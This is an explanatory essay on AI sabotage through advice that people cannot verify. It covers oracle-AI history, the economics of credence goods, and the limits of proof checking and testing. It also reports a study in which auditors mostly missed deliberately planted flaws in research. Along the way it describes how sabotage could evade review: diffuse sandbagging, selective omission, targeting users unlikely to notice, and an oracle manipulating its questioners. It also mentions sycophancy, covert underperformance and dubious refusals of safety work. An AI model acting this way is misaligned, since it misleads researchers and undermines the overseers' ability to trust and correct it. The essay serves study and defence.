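# Sabotage through AI advice that its human recipient cannot verify

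## What is sabotage through advice, and why might a human reader stop it?

Sabotage through advice is harm that an AI system causes by deliberately giving a person bad recommendations, which the person then carries out. Suppose a researcher can afford to run only one of three experiments and asks a language model which to choose. The model expects the second to produce a misleading result, so it recommends that one and gives sensible-sounding reasons. She runs it, believes the result, and spends the next few months building on it. The model had no access to her equipment or accounts and caused the harm only through the advice she followed.

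Restricting an AI system to advice is an old safety proposal, and it is appealing because nothing happens until a person agrees. How much that person helps depends on whether she can tell a bad experiment from a good one. This now matters in practice because AI developers plan to hand much of their own research over to AI, including safety research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) warn that a system with the wrong aims could then spoil the experiments people hope to use to evaluate and control it.

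### Terms

Advice is any model output, such as an answer, a plan, an analysis or suggested code, that changes the world only if a person decides to act on it. Human mediation means that a person reads, judges and carries out what the model proposes. A computer command is advice while it waits for a programmer's approval, but an action once the system may run it alone. Employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, use a coding assistant that allows both arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the assistant usually shows the user a command for review before running it, unless the command begins with a prefix that the user has already allowed.

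A model is misaligned when it acts on aims or dispositions that its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. Sabotage, a narrower term, means deliberately making work or a decision worse while appearing to help. A model does this deliberately if it could have given the better recommendation but gave the worse one because it was worse. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model has inner experience.

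Definitions of sabotage differ on whether it must be deliberate. Anthropic's includes a model inadvertently altering the results of safety research, while Shenoy and colleagues consider only deliberate sabotage. In their study, a human researcher stood in for a misaligned model, answering ten research questions honestly and then trying to reach a wrong conclusion on the same questions. Auditors had to work out which attempts were sabotaged. The auditors' instructions defined sabotage as a deliberate action that would lead the experiment to a wrong main result.

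### Error, flattery and refusal

An honest error is not sabotage. If the model recommends the second experiment because it has misread the literature, the researcher loses the same months, and the advice may be word for word the same. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) also distinguish sabotage from hallucination, in which a model confidently invents facts. Shenoy and colleagues likewise told their auditors to disregard messy code, mistakes that the researcher had caught and corrected, and reasonable errors that did not undermine the main conclusion.

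A reader who can check a recommendation does not need to know whether a flaw in it comes from sabotage or ignorance, because a bad experiment is worth declining either way. The motive matters when the reader has to rely on the model's record instead. Errors from ignorance occur wherever the model lacks knowledge, so a good record on similar questions is some evidence that the next answer is right. But a saboteur could answer ordinary questions well and give bad advice only where it would do the most damage, so its good record would be very little evidence that the next answer is right.

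Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, is a different fault from sabotage. VentureBeat reported that users complained ChatGPT had become overly deferential, and that OpenAI rolled back the updates responsible. A flattering model would recommend whichever experiment the researcher already seemed to favour. This is misalignment, since its developers did not intend it, and it can do damage. But the researcher can look for the error by asking again without showing her preference, because the error follows her own opinion, whereas a saboteur's error follows an aim she does not know.

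A user is better off when a model refuses openly, because she knows she has received nothing and can ask elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes refused certain safety research tasks for dubious reasons. Anthropic says these refusals are rare in ordinary use and easy to get around. Covert underperformance, in which a model does less than it could without telling the user, is closer to sabotage, but it need not be strategic. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account from OpenAI's side that the model may simply have disliked the tasks and avoided saying so.

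### What sabotaged advice looks like

The bad recommendation about the three experiments is an example of a flawed research suggestion. Other examples include a poor choice of training procedure, or a study that answers a different question from the one asked in a way that is easy to miss. These suggestions do harm by leading the researcher to believe the wrong things.

A model can also supply a program that does what the user asked but contains a security weakness, or a bug that shifts the results of an experiment in one direction. Anthropic considers the possibility that a model could leave weaknesses in the company's systems that later models would find easily but people would not. Such code counts as advice as long as a person must accept it before it is used.

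Selective analysis can mislead without containing any false statements. The model leaves out a result or overemphasizes a minor consideration, and the reader draws the wrong conclusion on their own. Anthropic describes a version of this in its discussion of "decision sabotage" in governments, where a model helps determine which information and ideas reach senior officials. Anthropic thinks a model would have to do this across many interactions, with both the officials and their advisers, to influence an important decision.

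Any of these can follow one of two patterns. The first, diffuse sabotage, consists of many small shortfalls that each look like ordinary poor work. For example, an assistant to a safety team might, week after week, propose slightly less promising research than it could have, write slow code, and occasionally misdiagnose a bug. Anthropic calls this diffuse sandbagging, where sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Each instance takes little skill, but to do catastrophic harm, a model would have to sandbag very often without performing conspicuously worse on safety work than on other work. Anthropic estimated that Opus 4.6 could not use diffuse sandbagging to make a given experiment or safeguard take its staff much more than four times as long, because people still took part in every critical stage of the work. Anthropic expected that limit to weaken as it automated more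 of its research.

Targeted sabotage consists of a few well-chosen flaws, each of which changes an important result or decision. One experiment by Shenoy and colleagues tested whether training could implant a hidden behaviour in a model. The human saboteur left out a permitted technique that would have helped, the implant failed, and the experiment returned a false negative. The researchers class this flaw as major because correcting it was necessary to recover the right answer. The saboteur also trained on 10,000 samples, where the honest attempt had used 20,000. The researchers class this flaw as minor because it weakened the effect but did not by itself account for the wrong conclusion. Of the 33 flaws in the whole study, 17 were major.

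Anthropic expects targeted sabotage to be harder to carry out than diffuse sabotage. The model would have to find the few places where a flaw matters greatly and nobody is likely to look, and research teams already try not to rely heavily on any one result. Anthropic therefore rated its monitoring a moderate safeguard against targeted sabotage and against weakened code, but a weak one against diffuse sabotage. These are the developer's judgements about one of its own models, and they rest more on argument than on measured detection rates. Anthropic's April 2026 report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same two patterns under almost the same names.

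### Oracle AI and tool AI

The idea of keeping a powerful AI safe by letting it only answer questions is older than language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined what they called Oracle AI, a system that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They assumed that an AI far more intelligent than people might have flawed goals, and asked whether confinement would contain it. They worried that such a system could still affect the world through its answers. A sufficiently skilled oracle might manipulate the people who question it by feigning goodwill, offering bribes, making threats, or giving answers whose consequences eventually lead someone to release it.

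Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, added a less dramatic danger, that people may come to depend on the oracle. He still judged oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, and thought that further precautions could make them safer still. One argument for that ranking is that an unconfined system could achieve by talking whatever an oracle can achieve through its answers, and could also act in other ways. But this comparison assumes that people behave the same way with both. If they trust an oracle more, or ask it more important questions, because it is "only" an oracle, it loses some of its safety advantage.

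Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow, change or ignore that route, and the software has no aim of its own that tricking the user would serve.

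Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool tells the user what the action is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. He thought that programmers could usually choose to build the tool, and that a very capable tool could then help with AI safety research without giving anyone reason to fear "being purposefully misled".

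Karnofsky distinguished this tool from an oracle. The oracles he had read about were agents that people had confined to a box and hoped to control. His tool had no motives, so there was nothing to confine. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but only by mistake. The person in his account is therefore a user choosing among routes. She is not on guard against the software, and his argument gives her no particular reason to be.

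His case is therefore only as good as his claim about motives, which he made for systems in which programmers can separate calculating from acting. Language models don't fit that description well. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and feedback, and nobody writes a scoring step separate from a display step. Removing a model's ability to execute commands turns it into an adviser, but it keeps whatever dispositions training gave it, and these shape its advice. Karnofsky later co-wrote Anthropic's pilot report with Bowman, and that report treats the absence of dangerous motives as something to establish by testing. Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals.

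### The argument that advice is safer than action

If the motives are in doubt, the protection has to come from the person. The argument that she provides it has four premises:

1. She can decline the advice.
2. She can ask for the reasons behind it.
3. She works slowly enough to notice trouble before it has gone far.
4. She can reverse course.

An AI that acts by itself may leave nobody with these opportunities. The conclusion of the argument is therefore that the same misaligned model will do less harm as an adviser than as an agent. This is plausible, but how much less harm it does depends on the assumptions about her judgement in each premise.

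The power to decline protects her only if she uses it on the right advice. Suppose that 10 of every 100 suggestions are sabotage, and that a reader who cannot tell them apart turns down half of everything. She accepts 5 bad suggestions and 45 sound ones, so one in ten of the suggestions she acts on is still sabotage. A reader who turns down 80% of the bad suggestions and 20% of the sound ones accepts 2 and 72, and the share falls below 3%. In general, if a share *p* of the advice is sabotage, and she declines sabotage with probability *d* and sound advice with probability *f*, then the share of sabotage in what she accepts is

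*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

When *d* equals *f*, this is *p*. Declining at random reduces the number of bad suggestions she acts on, but it reduces the number of good ones in the same proportion, and she could get the same effect by asking for less advice. This is a problem for the researcher with three experiments, who asked the model because she could not rank them herself.

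Asking for reasons can help her, because she may be able to check some of them even if she cannot check the advice itself. If the model recommends the second experiment because it costs least and an earlier team got a clear result with the same method, she can price the equipment and look up the earlier team. But both reasons could be true and the method might still be unable to separate two possible causes of the result. That fact would change her mind, and a model trying to mislead her would leave it out. So the premise assumes that either the model states the deciding fact or she knows enough to notice that it is missing. Anthropic also allows for a model that uses explanation as part of the sabotage, by persuading staff that something suspicious is to be expected.

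The argument that a slow pace protects against sabotage is strongest when advice is compared with what an unsupervised system could do in an afternoon. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models cannot reliably execute complex technical work and people review and revise everything the models produce. It considers sabotage highly plausible if models carry out large pieces of technical work much as senior employees do, with very little oversight. But the extra time helps a reader only if the sabotage leaves signs she can see. Faulty code may crash or fail a test while she is still working on it, whereas a misleading experiment can run smoothly and return a believable number. Anthropic expected informal monitoring by its researchers to work especially well where they could watch each step a model took, and monitoring in general to work less well for "suggesting hypotheses and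 interpreting results", which consist almost entirely of giving advice.

The best reason for optimism is that sabotage may be reversible. Anthropic argues that its staff could undo most of the harm from targeted sabotage if they caught it reasonably quickly, and that even a low detection rate would probably be enough, because one discovery would set off a search for the rest. That gives reviewers an advantage over a model that has to succeed repeatedly. But the argument only works if the person who finds a flaw recognises it as possible sabotage. If she takes it for an ordinary mistake, as she naturally would with each instance of diffuse sabotage, she will fix it without starting a search.

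It also depends on her learning that something went wrong. A bug stays in the code, where a later reader may find it. But the researcher who chose the second experiment has no data from the two she passed over, so she cannot tell from her own records that one of them would have given the right answer.

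## When can a person check advice from a system that knows more?

The researcher with three experiments needs to verify the model's recommendation, which means checking whether it is sound in a way that doesn't depend on trusting the model. She has five broad options.

| Way of checking | What it costs | What it misses | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Translating the claim and the argument into code | Whether the formal claim is the one she meant | Before she acts |
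| Running a test | Building the test, and machine time | Conditions that nobody tried | Usually before she relies on the advice |
| Following the reasons | Hours or weeks of skilled attention | Facts that the adviser left out | Before she acts |
| Waiting for the outcome | The damage itself, if the advice was bad | What the alternatives would have done | After she acts, sometimes by years |
| Asking someone else | A second expert's time | Mistakes that both advisers share | Before she acts, if anyone qualified is free |

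A person who knows less than the adviser can still check some advice. Someone who could not have found a proof can run a program that checks it, and a patient with no medical training can tell whether her headache has gone. How much each method of checking helps depends heavily on the kind of advice.

### A proof that a computer can check

Advice from a system that knows more is easiest to check in mathematics. According to *Transformation* in Quanta Magazine, a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. Many mathematicians write such proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks them. The kernel applies fixed logical rules, so the author's persuasiveness and reputation do not affect the result.

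On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. Only some came with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check, so the release offers a useful comparison. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% had a complete Lean proof, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. OpenAI said it would keep adding formal proofs, which may explain the difference.

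Readers had to check the rest by following the argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI revised another fourteen. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. None of these reports suggests that the model made the error on purpose. The kernel would have rejected the faulty step whether or not it was deliberate.

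Errors of this kind can spread because the manuscripts build on one another. One 62-page paper concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the paper depends on two other new results from the same release, which no one had confirmed. A mathematician who wants to rely on it therefore has to check three papers.

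Few people are qualified to check these manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty of the manuscripts in his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The model needed the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for an average result. If an expert needed 40 hours to referee each of the 722 manuscripts, the whole set would take 28,880 hours, or about fourteen years of full-time work for one person.

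A person checking a Lean proof can skip the argument, but she must read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. One 199-page manuscript in the release proves a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard mathematical library. Leech and colleagues conclude that there is "little room for rigging".

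A mathematician can have very good grounds for believing a theorem even when its proof is far too long for anyone to read. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about those same zeros, with the help of Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that his attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

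A person must still check that the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose a programmer wants a proof that her program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement, and Lean would accept the proof. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

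A reader may also want more from a manuscript than its main theorem, and the Lean proof may not cover the rest. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, which is true. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative everywhere between −1 and 1. The right factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the right factors, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

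They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, which makes it weaker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore probably holds, but a mathematician who builds on the paper's lemma is relying on a claim that the kernel never checked.

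### Programs, experiments and policies

Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that software works as intended, so a programmer could in principle demand a formal proof with any code a model suggests. But she would first have to write down exactly what the code should do, which nobody has done for most software. She usually runs tests instead, comparing the program's outputs on some inputs with the right answers. This takes minutes and does not require her to understand the code.

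Tests reveal only the faults that the chosen inputs trigger. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. If the program fails on a share *q* of inputs, then *n* random tests will all pass with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A thousand tests will almost always catch a fault that affects one input in a hundred, but they will miss a fault that affects one in a million 99.9% of the time. Testing is therefore much better at catching common faults than rare ones, whether they come from carelessness or sabotage. The programmer also needs tests that the model didn't write, because tests from the model are themselves advice that needs checking.

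No similar test settles whether an experimental design is good. The researcher mostly has to judge it by the reasons given, which may leave out the fact that matters. She can do somewhat better by trying the design on a case where she already knows the answer. If she worries that the experiment cannot separate two causes, she can simulate data in which only the first operates, then data in which only the second does, and run the planned analysis on both. If the results look the same, the design cannot separate the two causes. This check takes little effort and can be done before she collects real data, but she must have thought of both causes and know enough to simulate them.

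She could also ask a colleague. If each of them would catch 60% of serious flaws, independently of the other, together they would catch 84%. If they share the same training and blind spots, they may catch little more than 60%. The same is true of asking a second model, particularly one from the same developer. Bastounis and colleagues got useful help from GPT-6 Astra in comparing OpenAI's paper with its Lean code, because the model pointed to particular lines that they could read. A second opinion about which experiment is most promising gives her much less that she can check. Even with the finished code and results, the auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study struggled to spot deliberately flawed research.

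A policy recommendation is even harder to check. Suppose a ministry asks a model which of two training schemes would do more to reduce long-term unemployment over ten years. The ministry adopts the model's choice, and the rate falls from 6% to 5%. The other scheme would have brought it down to 4%, but the officials never see that, and they reasonably regard the policy as a success. After ten years, they have learned little about whether the model recommended the better scheme.

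Officials could learn more by randomly assigning districts to one scheme or the other, but they would have to run both and wait for the results. This only works for policies that can vary by district, which rules out treaties, for example. Bad advice can also accumulate during the wait, since a ministry that acts on 20 such recommendations a year will have acted on 200 before the first ten-year result arrives. Other experts can read the analysis sooner, but honest economists often disagree about long-run effects, so their disagreement would not show that anything was wrong with the advice.

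### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have long studied buyers who know less than sellers. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that a buyer can judge before buying, now called search goods, from experience goods, which she can judge only by using them. She can look at a dress in the shop, but she has to taste tinned tuna to find out whether she likes it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after normal use. In their example, a patient whose appendix is removed recovers in much the same way whether or not it was diseased, so she never learns whether she needed the operation.

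A theorem with a Lean proof is close to a search good, at least for a reader who can understand its statement. A program is partly an experience good, because its user will notice if it crashes or gives absurd answers. Its security is a credence quality for most users, who would not notice a weakness until somebody exploited it. The experimental design and the training scheme are mainly credence goods. The classification also depends on who receives the advice. A specialist might see at once that the second experiment cannot separate two causes, while the researcher might never find out.

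The distinction matters for a saboteur because buyers can punish bad sellers of experience goods. A customer who dislikes the tuna buys another brand, so a company that wants her money has to sell decent tuna. She cannot punish the surgeon in this way if she never learns that the operation was unnecessary. A model can likewise keep its users' trust if its flawed advice concerns credence qualities.

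### When expert sellers are honest

Many people still get honest service from surgeons and mechanics. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out conditions under which a market produces honest service. In the paper's model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and cannot tell which. A major repair fixes either problem, while a minor repair fixes only the minor one. The expert can cheat by doing too little, doing more than the customer needs, or charging for a major repair after doing a minor one.

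One economic model of expert services uses four conditions. Homogeneity means that customers have similar needs and risks. Commitment means that a customer who gets a diagnosis from an expert also has the repair done there. Liability means that the expert is held responsible for a repair that leaves the problem unsolved. Verifiability means that the customer can observe and prove which repair she received. When homogeneity and commitment hold, either liability or verifiability is enough for honest service.

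Whether an expert has reason to advise honestly depends largely on prices. Suppose a minor repair costs a garage 100 and a major one 300. If customers can verify which repair they received, the garage can charge 150 and 350. It makes 50 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If customers cannot verify this but the garage is liable for failures, it can charge 350 for any repair. It then prefers a minor repair whenever one will work, and liability prevents it from doing one that won't. The result assumes that an expert who gains nothing by cheating will be honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer later tested the theory on human subjects with Matthias Sutter in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011). Liability had a large effect on how honestly sellers behaved, and verifiability had little.

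A user can't detect covert underperformance by an AI adviser just by reading its advice. She can see what the model recommended, but not whether it could have recommended something better. The verifiability condition therefore seems to hold only in the sense that she has the advice in writing.

Liability applies only partly, at best. A model has no money to pay damages. A court or a contract could make its developer pay, which would give the developer a good reason to test and monitor the model. But the injured user must first show that the advice was bad. She may be able to do this if a program deleted her files, but the ministry would find it much harder with a training scheme that appeared to work.

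Users also differ in how much they know, and a model may learn this from the conversation. It could then give bad advice only to people who are unlikely to notice. Users aren't tied to the first model they consult, which is mostly to their benefit. Asking a second model costs almost nothing, whereas a driver who wants another diagnosis has to find another garage and pay for it.

The theory also assumes that the expert wants money, and this assumption matters more than any one condition. Equal profit margins keep the garage honest because profit is its only reason to cheat. They would not deter a model that gave bad advice for some other purpose. Developers can offer a model something like profit, since during training they reward the answers that reviewers rate highly. But the reviewers cannot see credence qualities either, so training rewards advice that looks good to them.

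### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, who then led the alignment team at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is generally easier than producing it. He hoped AI systems would do much of the research on making AI safe, so that people would only have to assess it. His examples included formal problems. Finding two numbers that multiply to 100,160,063 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 10,007 by 10,009. He also pointed out that people can compare smartphones they could never build, and that reviewers take hours to read a paper that took months of research.

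Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made the same claim about research and development in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), arguing that checking is much easier than producing in practically every field. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, illustrates why this is plausible. It took unusual insight to invent, but to check it, other laboratories only had to train one and measure how well it performed.

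Christiano was replying to *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Karnofsky had criticised. Yudkowsky argued that people cannot tell from inspecting the output of a system much smarter than themselves whether its consequences will be good. He compared them to people in the thirteenth century who could study every part of an air conditioner's design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they do not know.

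John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, also used an air conditioner as an example in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds I Learned From Air Conditioner Ratings On Amazon* (2022). Many portable units have a single hose that blows hot air out of the window. This draws warm outside air into the house through gaps elsewhere, which undoes some of the cooling. Buyers feel cold air from the machine and leave good reviews. Christiano disputed how large the loss is, but Wentworth's point was that buyers who could have discovered the problem did not think to look for it.

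Leike's formal problems fit the machine-checked theorem very well. They fit the others less well because, as Wentworth explained in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), computer scientists single out this class of problems for having solutions that are easy to check. Some other problems are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder still in general. These results concern the worst case and do not show that a nine-line theorem statement is hard to check.

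A program with tests is like a smartphone. A buyer can judge the screen and battery within a week, but not whether the phone has a hidden security weakness. People can still buy phones fairly safely, partly because specialists take them apart and manufacturers have a lot to lose. This supports Leike's hope that supervision can work, but the buyer's safety depends on more than their own judgement.

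Academic review is the closest of Leike's examples to experimental design, but it is a weaker example than the time saving suggests. Leike himself noted that reviewing is noisy. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees, which agreed on whether to accept about 77% of them. Because the conference rejected most papers, committees that decided at random would have agreed more than 60% of the time. Reviewing is quicker than research, but this does not show that a quick review finds the flaws that matter. Reviewers also generally assume that researchers are trying to get the right answer.

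Yudkowsky's example has a different weakness, which is that people in the thirteenth century could have switched the machine on and felt the cold air, even if they could not have followed the reasons. Mathematicians are in a similar position with the Riemann Hypothesis, because the kernel can check an argument that no person can follow. Yudkowsky could answer that a proof in pure mathematics does not contradict his claim, which is that no output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to make the world safe from other dangerous AIs. His example applies best to the policy recommendation, because the ministry cannot test the training scheme quickly and would not know which side effects to look for.

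Wentworth's example fits the four cases best because it doesn't depend on the adviser being vastly more intelligent. The sorting theorem that allows an empty list has the same kind of flaw, as do the program whose tests miss the important input and the experiment that cannot separate two causes. In each, a person could easily check the point once someone had raised it. This is some reason for optimism, since a second adviser only has to raise the right question, and one proposal is to have models argue against each other for this purpose. But a user who relies on her own checks has to think of the question herself, and the ministry may be unable to answer it even after thinking of it.

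People disagree partly about whether a user can insist on advice she can check. She can reject a program a model writes and ask for a simpler one or for a proof. In mathematics, this demand is becoming much easier to meet. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took eleven days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Quanta Magazine reports that by November they could do it in 30 hours. Christiano and Leike's position is well supported wherever a model's contribution to safety research can come with a proof or a measurement that people trust. But no comparable proof can establish that the second experiment is the best of the three, and if the researcher refused all such advice, she would have to choose without help.

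## Can flawed research advice get past expert reviewers?

The researcher with three experiments might decide that she is the wrong person to judge the model's recommendation and ask reviewers to do it. Scientific journals rely on reviewers, and people have occasionally tested them by planting errors in papers. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which the organisers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper, and they found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, describing what seems to be the same experiment, adds that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 test in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper and no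 reviewer found more than five.

A journal reviewer usually sees only the finished paper and assumes that its authors were trying to get it right. The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study missed most of the flaws even though they knew that sabotage was likely and had a log of how each project was done, help from AI systems, and permission to rerun anything they liked.

### Ten questions and twenty-two records

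The study came mainly from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Its organisers chose ten new research questions, each small enough to answer in under two weeks. One was whether a model can learn to predict how finetuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) will change another model's behaviour. Another was whether telling a model to adopt a different model's identity changes how it acts. Because the questions were new, no person or AI auditor could look up or remember the right answer.

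The researcher who stood in for a misaligned model first answered all ten questions honestly. Then, already knowing the honest results, the researcher returned to nine of the questions and tried to reach a different main conclusion. Three of the nine got two sabotaged versions each, which made 12 sabotaged records and 10 honest ones. Software logged file changes and terminal commands, but not the researcher's conversations with coding assistants. Each record ended with a written report.

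The auditors' instructions described four kinds of flaw: poor design, errors in the code, misleading presentation of the results, and answering a different question from the one asked.

A project can have a design flaw even when every line of its code is correct. The instructions gave the example of a study on whether training improves a model's chess. If the researcher tests only an unsuitable training method, they will wrongly conclude that training doesn't help.

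Twenty-five people with varying experience of machine learning and AI safety carried out 104 audits, between three and six for each record. The organisers told them that any record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. For each audit they had 90 minutes of active work, not counting time spent writing up their findings or waiting for experiments to run. They received two audits that Claude Opus 4.8 had already written, and could use any AI agent released by 1 June 2026. At the end, they stated a probability that the record was sabotaged and made five specific guesses about what was wrong, with a fix for each. They then found out the truth, so anyone who did several audits could learn the saboteur's habits.

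### What the auditors caught

The auditors were only slightly more suspicious of the sabotaged records. The median probability of sabotage they gave was 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for honest ones. AUROC is the chance that a reviewer rates a random sabotaged record as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. This is consistent with people being no better than chance at detecting sabotage, or being moderately good at it.

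The auditors were poor at telling sabotaged records from honest ones, whatever cut-off was used for an alarm. If an alarm means a stated probability of sabotage of at least 50%, they raised one in 55% of audits of sabotaged records and 35% of audits of honest ones. With a cut-off of 30%, the figures were 82% and 73%, and with a cut-off of 70%, they were 22% and 20%. By average squared error, a common measure of accuracy, the auditors did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

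A reviewer who cannot tell whether a project was sabotaged could still help by finding its flaws. The 12 sabotaged records contained 33 planted flaws. Counting each flaw once for every audit of its record gives 155 chances to find a flaw. The auditors fully identified the flaw in 17% of these cases, partly identified it in 9% and missed it in 74%. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not identified, even in part, by any human auditor. In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records, the auditor found none of the major flaws, meaning those that had to be corrected to reach the right conclusion.

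Finding one flaw did not lead auditors to the others. The sabotaged project on predicting the effects of finetuning had three major flaws. Four of its five human auditors fully identified the same flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two. Anthropic expects that discovering one act of sabotage would prompt a search for others. But these auditors were already searching for flaws, and a team that fixed only the one they found would still have had an unsound project.

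These figures may also overstate the auditors' success, because a correct guess counted in full even if the auditor had little confidence in it. On sabotaged records, correct guesses had a median confidence of 30%, compared with 20% for guesses that matched no planted flaw. Of the 259 guesses with a recorded confidence, 195 matched no planted flaw. Some of those may have identified other real problems, but a research team receiving such a report would have a list of fixes, most of them irrelevant to the sabotage, and little indication of which to try first.

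Giving auditors more time did not clearly help. The AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, but the interval for the change runs from −0.13 to 0.24. Using more auditors may help more. With half credit for partial identification, a single audit scored 22% across all the flaws, while combining the best diagnoses from every human audit of a record scored 47%. Three separate half-hour audits also recovered more of the major flaws (39%) than one 90-minute audit (25%). Both comparisons assume that somebody can pick the correct diagnosis out of several reports, and the auditors' own confidence would not have made that easy.

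Three AI models judged how far each sabotaged report departed from the honest one. The size of the departure had almost no relationship with how suspicious the human auditors were (a correlation of 0.10). With only twelve records, this is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that more damaging sabotage is easier to notice.

### Are AI auditors better?

Shenoy and colleagues also asked nine AI models to audit the same records. The three that found the most flaws did better than the average human auditor. The figures in brackets in the table are 95% intervals for each model's lead.

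| Auditor | AUROC | Lead over humans | Flaws fully identified | Lead over humans, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI help | 0.59 | | 17% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 0.15 (−0.11 to 0.39) | 26% | 8 (−2 to 17) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.33) | 32% | 14 (−6 to 34) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 0.06 (−0.16 to 0.26) | 27% | 10 (−2 to 22) |

Every interval includes zero, so the study does not establish that any of these models is better than people at the task, though the evidence leans that way. The researchers developed the models' instructions on four of the ten projects, which could have given the models an advantage. But when they left those four out, the human AUROC fell to 0.51 and Claude Fable 5.1's rose to 0.79. The models also could not run experiments or learn from feedback.

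However, the comparison is partly between older and newer models, because almost all the auditors reported using AI agents, and those available to them were older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A person working with a current model might do better than either the people or the models in the table.

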